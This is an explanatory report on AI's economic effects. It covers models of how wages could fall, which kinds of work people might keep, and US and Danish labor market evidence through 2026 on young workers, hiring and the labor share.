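How far wages would fall depends heavily on how much the economy relies on fixed resources. Suppose machines can replace people in every task, the owners of fixed resources always receive 10% of income, and technology doesn't improve. Each tenfold increase in the number of machines then lowers wages by about 21%, so the number of machines would have to grow ten-billion-fold for wages to fall to a tenth of their starting level. If the owners' share is 30%, each tenfold increase halves wages, and a roughly 2,000-fold increase is enough to reduce them to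 a tenth. If the economy had trouble doing without fixed resources, that share would probably grow as the resources became scarcer relative to machines.

If the number of machines grew 2.5-fold a year, these increases would take about 25 years and 8 years. Compute has grown that fast, but the stock of buildings, vehicles and other equipment never has. Better technology could also offset the fall in wages. In the 10% case, productivity would have to grow by nearly 10% a year to hold wages steady while machines multiplied 2.5-fold a year.

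Barnett agrees that technology could keep wages stable or rising for many years after AGI arrives, but doesn't expect this to last. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must therefore slow eventually, and then fixed resources would push wages down. When people do the work, wages can fall only so far before workers can't feed themselves and the workforce shrinks. Machines would keep running at any wage that covered their energy, which could be much less than a person needs.

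He guesses, without using a model, that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. The argument from physical limits is strong, but it concerns the very long run and doesn't support expecting a collapse by 2045. For wages to fall that far within 20 years, growth in the number of AI workers would have to outpace growth in equipment, resources and technology all at once, soon after developers achieve AGI.

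Even if wages fell below subsistence, people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. Total income rises in all of these models, and most of it goes to whoever owns the compute and the scarce resources. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing its returns. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil revenue in a public fund, as an exception among countries whose wealth comes mainly from minerals. Monarchs or a few oligarchs control many of the others. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, which would make them harder to tax when most people had come to depend on that tax revenue.

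## Which work might people keep even if machines could do it?

People might keep some work that machines could do because customers want a person, because the law requires one, or because the work consists of owning or governing. Such work could stay with people even if machines could do everything. Other kinds of work that people have been predicted to keep involve something machines still do badly or expensively, so they would shrink as machines improved. The work Restrepo calls supplementary, which Fortune (2026) describes as jobs less important to growth, would stay with people only while compute had more valuable uses.

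### Jobs whose parts depend on each other

A lawyer's brilliant argument is worth little if the filing is late. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model such jobs by multiplying the quality of each task together, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each worker in the model has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better.

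The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model step by step. Suppose a job has $n$ tasks, and a worker with skill $a$ divides $h$ hours equally among them. If machines do $k$ of the tasks at quality $\theta$, output is

$$Y_k=\theta^k\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

A lawyer who reviews documents, researches the law and advises the client, each at quality 1, has an output of 1. If a machine takes over the review at the same quality, the lawyer does the other two tasks at quality 1.5, and output rises to 2.25. If a machine also takes over the research, the lawyer gives advice of quality 3, and output rises to 3. The first machine can be worse at review than the lawyer was and still raise output, as long as its quality is above 0.44.

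Now suppose machines learn to give advice too, at the same quality as their other work:

| Quality of machines | Output if the lawyer gives the advice | Output if machines do everything | What the lawyer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

The last column shows the most a firm would pay to keep the lawyer, ignoring the cost of the machines. This amount doubles as machines improve from quality 1 to quality 2, then falls to zero. Gans similarly warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that wages are hard to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the worker may be more valuable while the firm's alternative is also better.

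The example probably overstates the lawyer's value, since three times as many hours rarely produce advice that is three times as good. With smaller gains from extra time, the lawyer's value would peak lower and disappear sooner. Higher output per lawyer also doesn't guarantee more jobs for lawyers. As with bank tellers, employment depends on how much more of the service people buy.

Firms also have the most to gain from automating a job's last remaining task. Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. Suppose 50 people do the job and earn $80,000 each. If this is their only remaining task, automating it saves the firm $4 million a year, and the firm recovers its money in two and a half years. If they also do 19 other equally long tasks, automating this one saves at most 5% of the workers' time, worth $200,000 a year, and the firm needs at least 50 years to recover its money.

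Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on most measures of exposure. About 3 million Americans drive trucks. Long-haul drivers mostly do one task, while consultants do seven or eight that depend on each other. But if machines took over all but one of a consultant's tasks, the consultant would be in the truck driver's position. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve smoothly, so the change could be abrupt.

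*The task is not the job*, from Silicon Continent, makes the related argument that many jobs survive because firms buy bundles of tasks. Firms can also change which tasks they bundle together. Gans describes a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could combine consultation and oversight of the AI in one broad job, or split them between a senior clinician and a specialist. Some human work remains either way, but the radiologist who used to read the scans may not be the best person to do it.

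### Simple tasks and expert tasks

The tasks that remain after automation also determine who can do a job. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* compares two office jobs. Forty years ago, both seemed bound to disappear because computers were good at routine work. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with problem-solving and complicated reconciliations. Scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, so inventory clerks were left mostly with counting and stocking shelves.

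| Occupation | Tasks that computers took | Wages | Employment | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | The simpler ones | +39% | −32% | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | The expert ones | −13% | +175% | +139% |

*The last column multiplies the changes in wages and employment.*

Fewer people could do the accounting clerks' remaining work, so those who could earned more. The inventory clerks' remaining work was open to more people, and competition among them held down pay. The growth of online shopping surely added inventory jobs too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise. Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measure the expertise a task requires by how specialized the words in its description are. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, while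 employment tended to fall.

AI that writes routine code removes the dull part of a senior software engineer's job, but it also removes the skill that justified a junior engineer's salary. The effect on a job can also reverse over time. Amazon's software took much of the expertise out of warehouse work, but as robots take over the lifting, the remaining jobs may become fewer, more technical and better paid.

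All of this assumes that some work will remain for people. In chess and Go, teams of a person and a machine briefly beat either alone, until machines improved enough that the person no longer helped. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

### When firms automate only part of a task

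Firms may leave part of a task to people because making a model fully accurate is expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats the automation of each task as a matter of degree. A model gets more accurate with more data, more parameters and more training, but each gain costs more than the last. A firm does best to stop when the next gain would cost more than the labor it would save, and to have people handle the cases the model can't.

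The team applied this to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting baggage. If every firm has to develop its own system, only 10.8% of the pay for these tasks is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that, and complete automation for 2.4.

Li and colleagues conclude that partially automating tasks is often the best long-run choice. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass reports that Martin Fleming, one of the team, called partial automation "pervasive" at an MIT conference. But the paper's own figures for shared systems suggest otherwise. If firms in the same narrow industry share a system, work accounting for 96.7% of the pay becomes worth automating. If the whole economy shares one, the figure rises to 99.6%, including 95.8 percentage points from complete automation.

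Li and colleagues call economy-wide sharing of a model an upper bound, and firms still pay to fit a shared model into their work. But AI companies already sell the same general model to customers in every industry, which is much closer to sharing than to each firm building its own. People would keep difficult tasks longer. With industry-wide sharing, machines would do almost all of an airport screener's visual work but less than half of a zoologist's, because a zoologist has to tell apart more than 250 kinds of animal. People would keep this work because accurate AI is expensive, so they would keep less of it if AI became cheaper.

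### Customers who want a person

A preference for people could protect some jobs however good machines became. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley that separates objections to AI's poor performance from objections on principle. The survey asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations today, and in 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a person, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* Harvard's D3 Institute reports that better performance made no difference for clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

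Nobody in the survey had to pay for a preference. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, ran an experiment in which people did. They gave 654 participants the beginning of a short story, labeled as the work of either a person or an AI, then asked how much of their earnings from the study they would give up to read the rest. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story, and 40% said they would pay less for AI writing. Yet the two groups offered about the same amount, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025)

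Art prints gave a different result. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid on them. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more, apparently because they felt that AI could always make another. The experiments may differ because a story is just as good when a million others have read it, whereas a unique print appeals partly because nobody else has it. If so, the premium for human work is largest for goods that few people can own, so it is a poor basis for mass employment.

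Buyers also have to know whether a person made the product. In a pretest at Columbia Business School, people generally couldn't tell human art from AI art, even when they were sure they could. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports that listeners enjoy AI music, and may even prefer it, until they learn where it came from. Unless buyers have labels they can trust, a seller can pass off machine work as human and charge the premium for human work. Nursing and childcare don't have this problem as long as people can tell robots from humans.

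#### Would richer customers buy more human work?

Imas expects AI to move jobs into a "relational sector", where the worker is part of what the customer buys. This sector includes teaching, care, hospitality and live performance. When machines made food cheap, people spent the savings on other things, and Imas expects cheap AI products to have the same effect. He cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of past shifts between sectors to rising incomes. He also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

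Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Philip Trammell, begins with a strong version of this case. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

$$u=N\left(1-e^{-K/N}\right)+\left(1-e^{-L}\right)$$

where $K$ is the quantity of machine-made goods, $L$ is the quantity of goods that only people can provide, and $N$ is the most satisfaction that machine-made goods can give. If $N$ is 10, people care far more about machine-made goods. But they eventually have so many that another one is worth almost nothing, and they spend nearly all their money on each other's work.

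Trammell doubts this outcome because inventors keep raising $N$. Someone in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. With $L$ fixed at 1, the formula gives very different results depending on whether invention keeps up:

| Machine-made goods ($K$) | Share of spending on human work if $N$ stays at 10 | Share if $N$ grows in step with $K$ |
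|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Even people who can afford human work may not choose it. Many would already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver at the same price. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might not want to spend an evening at a human concert, even with free tickets, because they would enjoy the machine-made entertainment more. The very rich may also compete for status by owning companies instead of employing people.

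Imas replies that labor's share of income may well fall while the relational sector remains substantial, and that rich households already spend more on relational services. Trammell answers that this was also true in the Dark Ages, and that although people are now hundreds of times richer, the share they spend on human performers is still close to zero.

Trammell has the stronger argument about performers. Care and teaching are harder to judge. Spending on them grew a great deal as countries got richer, but no machine could nurse a patient or run a classroom at the time. The record can't show how much of that spending came from a preference for human workers and how much from the lack of an alternative.

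### Laws that require a person

Lawmakers often want a human to be legally responsible for a diagnosis, a verdict or a flight, because a court can fine, disbar or imprison a person. U.S. airlines must have two pilots in the cockpit, although the autopilot does much of the flying.

Rules that require a human worker can outlast any technical need for one. New Jersey banned self-service gasoline in 1949, and attendants were still filling tanks there more than seventy years later, long after drivers in other states had begun pumping their own gas. Oregon kept a similar ban from 1951 until 2023, with some exceptions in its last years.

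When the law requires a person to be involved, the number of jobs it protects depends on what that person must do. If a doctor must see each patient for 20 minutes, the law protects most of the doctor's hours. If the doctor only has to spend one minute approving an AI system's decision, one doctor can handle as many patients as 20 did before. Liability mostly creates a need for someone who can be held responsible, and one person can be responsible for a great deal of work.

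Protecting a job also gives firms more reason to automate it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) find that automation tends to target jobs in which licensing, bargaining or custom raises pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. A license can therefore encourage firms to automate every task it doesn't reserve for people, and it gives them a reason to lobby against the license. If Friis and Riley's survey is right, much of the public would side with the firms once AI was better and cheaper.

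Workers may also value protected jobs less. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models how a capable machine can make human work less meaningful before it eliminates any jobs. If wages adjust fully, employers have to pay workers more to make up for the lost meaning, which can make automation more likely.

### Owning and governing

People can own machines no matter how capable they become. Autor and Thompson propose giving everyone a share of the economy's productive assets from birth, so that people would still receive dividends if their labor lost its value.

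Owners and managers would also keep some work, since someone must decide what the machines should do. Silicon Continent adds that organizations allocate authority and settle conflicts, and that AI may be able to help the people who do this without being able to replace them. Employees may well accept a decision from a manager that they would resent from software. But firms need this kind of management because they have employees, so a firm with hardly any would need little of it.

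Voters could insist on human politicians and judges indefinitely, but there are few such jobs. The Census Bureau counted about 513,000 elected officials in the United States in 1992, equal to 0.3% of today's workforce, and many were part-time. Officials could also hand most of their reading, drafting and analysis to machines and keep only the final decision.

Political power matters more as a way to protect the other kinds of work people might keep, because voters can demand laws that reserve work for people. Autor and Thompson fear that a democracy might not last if most citizens looked like claimants instead of contributors. In that case, the laws protecting human work would weaken as people came to need them more.

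### How many people, and at what pay?

The size of the refuge depends on how strong a preference for people has to be before it counts:

| Work included | US workers | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy, childcare workers and therapists | About 2 million | 1% |
| Nurses, care aides, childcare workers and school teachers | About 12 million | 8% |
| Everyone in Imas's relational categories | Nearly 50 million | 31% |

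*The first two rows are rough totals based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2024.*

The last row overcounts the jobs that customers want a person to do, because it covers whole industries, including workers most customers never meet, such as hospital billing clerks and restaurant dishwashers. The first row may undercount them, because people who would accept a robot nurse in principle might still pay extra for a human one. A reasonable guess is about a tenth of today's jobs, though demand for such work could grow as people got richer.

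Customers have time for much more work of this kind. If each of about 340 million Americans wanted one hour a day of another person's undivided attention, that would take nearly 70 million full-time workers. If they were happy to share that hour in groups of 20, it would take about 3.5 million.

Today's pay doesn't reliably predict what these jobs would pay. In 2024 the median registered nurse earned about $94,000, while the median care aide earned about $35,000 and the median childcare worker about $32,000. Much of the gap reflects nurses' medical expertise. If machines supplied that expertise and patients wanted a person only for company and reassurance, far more people could do the job, and nurses' pay would move toward that of aides, much as happened to inventory clerks. People who had lost other jobs would also compete for the work.

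Growth could offset this. Labor now receives roughly 60% of income. By the wage identity, with the same number of workers, average pay stays at today's level if

share of income spent on human work = 60% ÷ growth in output per worker

where growth is the number of times larger output per worker has become. If it has doubled, people must spend 30% of all income on human work to keep average pay where it is. If it has risen tenfold, 6% is enough. If it has risen a hundredfold, 0.6% is enough, which is slightly more than wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation take today, by Trammell's figures.

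Even a weak preference for human workers could support decent wages in a very rich economy, provided that land and housing had not become too expensive. Wages are at greater risk if machines take over most work before the economy has grown much. If people spent 6% of income on human labor in an economy twice as productive as today's, that would support only a fifth of today's average pay across the workforce, or today's pay for a fifth of workers.

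## What do labor market data show so far?

By late 2026, AI had not caused job losses large enough to stand out in national statistics. AI has probably made it harder for some young Americans to get their first office job, though researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty is due to AI. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the United States.

### How many people use AI at work

Surveys from 2026 give very different figures for AI use:

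| What the survey counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| Firms, each counted once (Census Bureau) | About 20% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | Over 40% |
| Business customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, that pay for AI | Over 50% |
| Firms, weighted by number of employees (survey of executives) | Over 80% |

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, attributes most of the spread in estimates of AI use to differences in method and in who takes part. Suppose an economy has 80 firms with five employees each and 20 firms with 500 each. If only the large firms use AI, 20% of firms use it, but those firms employ 96% of workers. Large firms are in fact more likely to use AI.

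AI adoption is rising quickly. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Tucker Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of firms in a Dallas Fed survey of Texas businesses used AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier. But in the Census Bureau's survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, and gains were as common as losses.

People who do the same work also differ in whether they use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of Americans about their tasks. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow": workers in many occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Studies of AI and jobs usually sort workers by their occupation's exposure, so they treat users and non-users in the same occupation as equally affected, which makes any effect of AI harder to detect.

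### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to compare workers of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They updated the results in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

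Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. It grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The gap between the two groups is therefore

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%$$

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% gap partly reflects employment growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Without that growth, the gap would be 11%. Some of the growth may come from people who would otherwise have taken an exposed job. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 young workers, and 50 people who would have become programmers work in restaurants instead. The groups now have 950 and 1,050 workers, a gap of nearly 10%, although nobody is out of work.

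Several details suggest that AI is part of the cause. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement their work. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, such as textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on tacit knowledge. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the cause were a technology that learns mainly from text. The gap also remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for remote work and exposure to interest rates.

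But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In the 2025 version, it was 16% after controlling for events that affected a whole firm. With improved data, estimates of that kind still go in the same direction, but they now depend more on the choice of statistical method. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, without claiming that AI caused all of what happened. AI's own contribution is probably well below 19%.

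A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), groups new graduates by major. Among those with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This may help explain why the payroll study finds little change in base pay. Firms can keep junior analysts' salaries the same while hiring fewer of them, and the graduates who have to take other jobs then earn less. Many of the telephone operators displaced by dial exchanges also moved to lower-paying work.

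### Fewer hires without more layoffs

The payroll study finds that employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and other data on unemployment fit this. When the flows into and out of unemployment balance, the unemployment rate is

$$u=\frac{s}{s+f}$$

where $s$ is the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs each month and become unemployed, and $f$ is the share of unemployed people who find work. If $s$ is 1% and $f$ is 25%, unemployment is 3.8%. If $f$ drops to 20%, unemployment rises to 4.8% without a single extra layoff.

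*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a November study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving their jobs any faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo 2026) finds that people in occupations with high AI exposure and adoption have also become less likely to switch jobs.

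AI can't be the whole reason for slow hiring, because people in occupations less exposed to AI have trouble finding work too. According to the Richmond Fed, the job-finding rate of people with a strong attachment to work fell by 13 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025, compared with 2 points for people who move in and out of work more often. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds that the decline was steepest for strongly attached workers in highly exposed occupations. But less exposed workers account for about half of the decline since mid-2023.

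Job searches may sometimes lengthen even when employers want just as many people. Brookings raises the possibility that AI makes hiring work worse, as applicants and employers automate their sides of the process. If applicants can send hundreds of applications with little effort, employers may take longer to find the right person for a job they still want to fill. AI would then be raising unemployment without taking over any of the tasks in that job.

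#### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) covers a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

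The shortfall is relative to a trend line, so its size depends on how long the old trend would have lasted. Even if white-collar employment had stayed at its April 2023 level, it would now be 800,000 jobs below the trend. More than half of the shortfall is therefore predicted growth that didn't happen, and the rest is a fall in the number of jobs. If other factors slowed white-collar employment growth by about 0.65 percentage points a year after 2019, they would account for the whole shortfall. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible factors.

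Their figures on job advertisements are closer to a test of AI's effect on jobs. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with the payroll study, but the drop is small.

### Did the trouble start before ChatGPT?

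In March 2022, the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. Technology companies had also just hired heavily during the pandemic. The higher rates and the earlier hiring both gave employers a reason to stop recruiting programmers several months before ChatGPT was released.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims, which record claimants' most recent occupation, to test when unemployment risk rose in AI-exposed occupations. People in these occupations normally have a 20% to 80% lower risk of claiming than people in less exposed ones, but that advantage began to shrink in early 2022. The risk rose most for computer and mathematical occupations, then flattened after ChatGPT's release. If AI were the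 cause, it should have risen faster after the release.

Unemployment claims leave out most people looking for a first job, so the team also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 and 2022 started fewer jobs in the most exposed occupations than earlier classes had at the same stage, and this gap also appeared before ChatGPT's release.

This is strong evidence that AI didn't start the decline, and any study that attributes the whole decline since November 2022 to AI will overstate its effect. It is weaker evidence about later years. The claims analysis covers the period up to 2024, and the payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that, relative to other young workers, those in exposed jobs had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below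 it. SIEPR notes that when the team controlled for other causes, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024, by which time firms were using AI more and the models were better.

Some of Frank and colleagues' own results are compatible with a later effect of AI. For jobs that started after ChatGPT's release, the pay advantage of more exposed occupations was about 11% smaller than before, and job searches that ended in such jobs took longer. The salaries are model estimates because LinkedIn profiles don't list pay.

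Frank and colleagues emphasize a more hopeful result from university syllabuses. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the tasks that AI can do, such as writing and coding, found jobs sooner and earned more. But the difference in pay was tiny and could be due to chance. One standard deviation more of this coursework went with pay that was 0.3% of a standard deviation higher. These results give some reason to doubt that such courses have become worthless, but little reason to choose them.

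### Studies that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the summer of 2026, when a new class entered the job market and AI was in wider use than ever. They used data on graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree, taken from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared that summer with the previous four summers because unemployment among these graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year.

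They found no spike in unemployment among young graduates, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but that broader rate didn't rise significantly either. They also found some sign of higher unemployment in occupations suited to remote work.

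The result rules out a sudden collapse in graduate employment, which some executives had predicted for that summer, but there could still be a smaller effect. If a survey reaches 2,000 recent graduates each summer and 7% of them are unemployed, the margin of error on the change from one summer to the next is about 1.6 points. If a third of graduates want jobs exposed to AI, and AI raises unemployment among them by 3 points, the overall rate rises by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. A gradual rise is also harder to detect than a sudden one. SIEPR puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

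The same problem of scale affects studies of the whole workforce. In October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations did not clearly follow AI's arrival either. Brookings adds that the mix has changed about as fast over the past three years as it did after commercial computers spread in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. That is only mildly reassuring, since both technologies later changed a great deal of work.

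Dallas Fed figures suggest that the decline in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI would barely affect the national unemployment rate. These occupations employed 16.4% of workers aged 20 to 24 in November 2022 and 15.5% in September 2025. This age group is about 9% of the labor force, so the drop amounts to 0.08% of the labor force, or roughly 140,000 people. Even if all of them had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by less than 0.1 percentage points.

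#### Denmark

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard link surveys about AI use to Danish government records of jobs and pay. Their original study, from 2025, covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers. AI users reported saving about 3% of their working time. SIEPR reports that AI has changed which tasks these workers do and how they spend their time, but has not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings.

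Registers measure pay and hours far more accurately than surveys do, so this is good evidence that AI had little effect on the pay and hours of people who already had jobs. But the original surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could finish long projects. A comparison of existing workers would also miss most of the effect if firms respond to AI by leaving junior positions unfilled.

#### Firms that buy AI

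Employment at American firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years, according to a Ramp study that SIEPR cites. The firms that spent the most on AI per employee drove the increase. It is hard to know whether AI helped them grow, since firms that are already growing have more money to spend on it. The adopters may also have taken business from competitors that then cut jobs.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) also uses data on individual firms but finds that they are replacing labor with AI at a twentieth of the cost or less. According to the paper, this doesn't show that total demand for labor has fallen, because firms may hire even more people to install and maintain AI systems. The two studies don't contradict each other, since a firm can replace some workers with AI and still grow.

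### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they measure exposure to AI differently. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much workers currently use it. A fall in clerical employment would therefore be evidence of an effect under the first measure and evidence against one under the second. In SIEPR's comparison, which uses exposure scores from 2021, before ChatGPT, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, whereas Kaymak finds a larger rise in exposed occupations. The choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because an earlier version of SIEPR's comparison gave broadly similar results with several measures.

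AI's effect on employment probably depends on workers' age. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites one study that found rising employment in sectors exposed to AI up to 2024 and another that found less early-career hiring in exposed industries. Both can be right if firms keep or add experienced staff while hiring fewer beginners.

The studies also measure different kinds of harm. Imagine a graduate who would have become a programmer but can't find a programming job:

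| Measure | Graduate takes a restaurant job | Graduate keeps looking |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment by occupation (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Gap widens, and restaurant growth widens it further | Gap widens |
| Outcomes by major (*Graduating into Disruption*) | Earnings fall | Employment falls |
| Graduate unemployment (Fairlie and Wu) | No change | Unemployment rises |
| Unemployment claims by last occupation (Frank and colleagues) | No change | Usually no change, because the graduate can't claim |

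If most of these graduates take other jobs, the payroll gap could be large with little change in graduate unemployment. The data roughly fit this pattern, as do the lower earnings in *Graduating into Disruption*. Most likely, AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations since about 2024, on top of a slowdown with other causes, and many of those affected have found different and often worse-paid work.

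### Productivity and the labor share

If AI were replacing large amounts of labor, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

In experiments, AI often saves far more time than this. SIEPR cites a call center where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15%, and a test in which programmers finished a task 56% faster. The effect on the whole economy can be much smaller. If 40% of workers use AI and each saves 3% of working time, as in Denmark, total productivity rises by 1.2%. Spread over three years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations. The savings are probably larger with current AI, but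 firms also spend time and money reorganizing before they benefit.

Labor's share of income has reached a record low on one measure. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure is narrower than the labor shares of around 60% that economists often use, mainly because it leaves out self-employed people's earnings.

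The record low in labor's share is weak evidence that AI is displacing workers, because the share had been falling for decades before ChatGPT. High profits at companies that sell chips and computing power can also lower it, even if no worker loses a task to a machine. Average hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by labor's share, so with output per hour growing by 2.1% a year, pay keeps growing unless the share falls by more than about one percentage point in a year.

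### Current effects and near-total replacement

The pattern in the payroll data does little to favor either partial automation or near-total replacement, because both could begin this way. A firm that stops hiring junior analysts because AI can do their work would do so whether AI later replaced its senior analysts or never improved again. Firms that train few beginners now will eventually run short of experts and have a reason to recruit again, unless AI acquires the tacit knowledge of experienced staff. Because it takes years to turn a beginner into an expert, that shortage would not appear in data from 2026.

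The lack of widespread job losses is equally uninformative about the long run. The latest payroll figures end in June 2026, when most firms were still experimenting with older models and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise for a while even in economies where machines soon learn to do everything. The studies follow existing occupations, so they can't show whether people or machines are getting the new tasks.

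## What early signs would tell partial automation from near-total replacement?

Layoffs in jobs exposed to automation, rising average wages and modest economic growth are all likely early on, whether machines eventually do some tasks or nearly all of them. In either case, firms would start with the work that is easiest to automate. Wages can rise for a long time before they fall, and growth can look the same for decades in both cases.

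Korinek and colleagues accept that AI's small effects on the American labor market so far fit both their "modest change" scenario and the beginning of their "extreme change" scenario. In the first, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030, and in the second, nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) is unemployed by then. Almost all the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027.

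Average wages would be a misleading sign even in the extreme scenario. By 2030, cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, but everyone else earns 34% more. If the two groups were the same size and had started with equal pay, the average wage would be about 11% higher than without AI. The model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which could undo the other workers' gain.

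### How much a sign is worth

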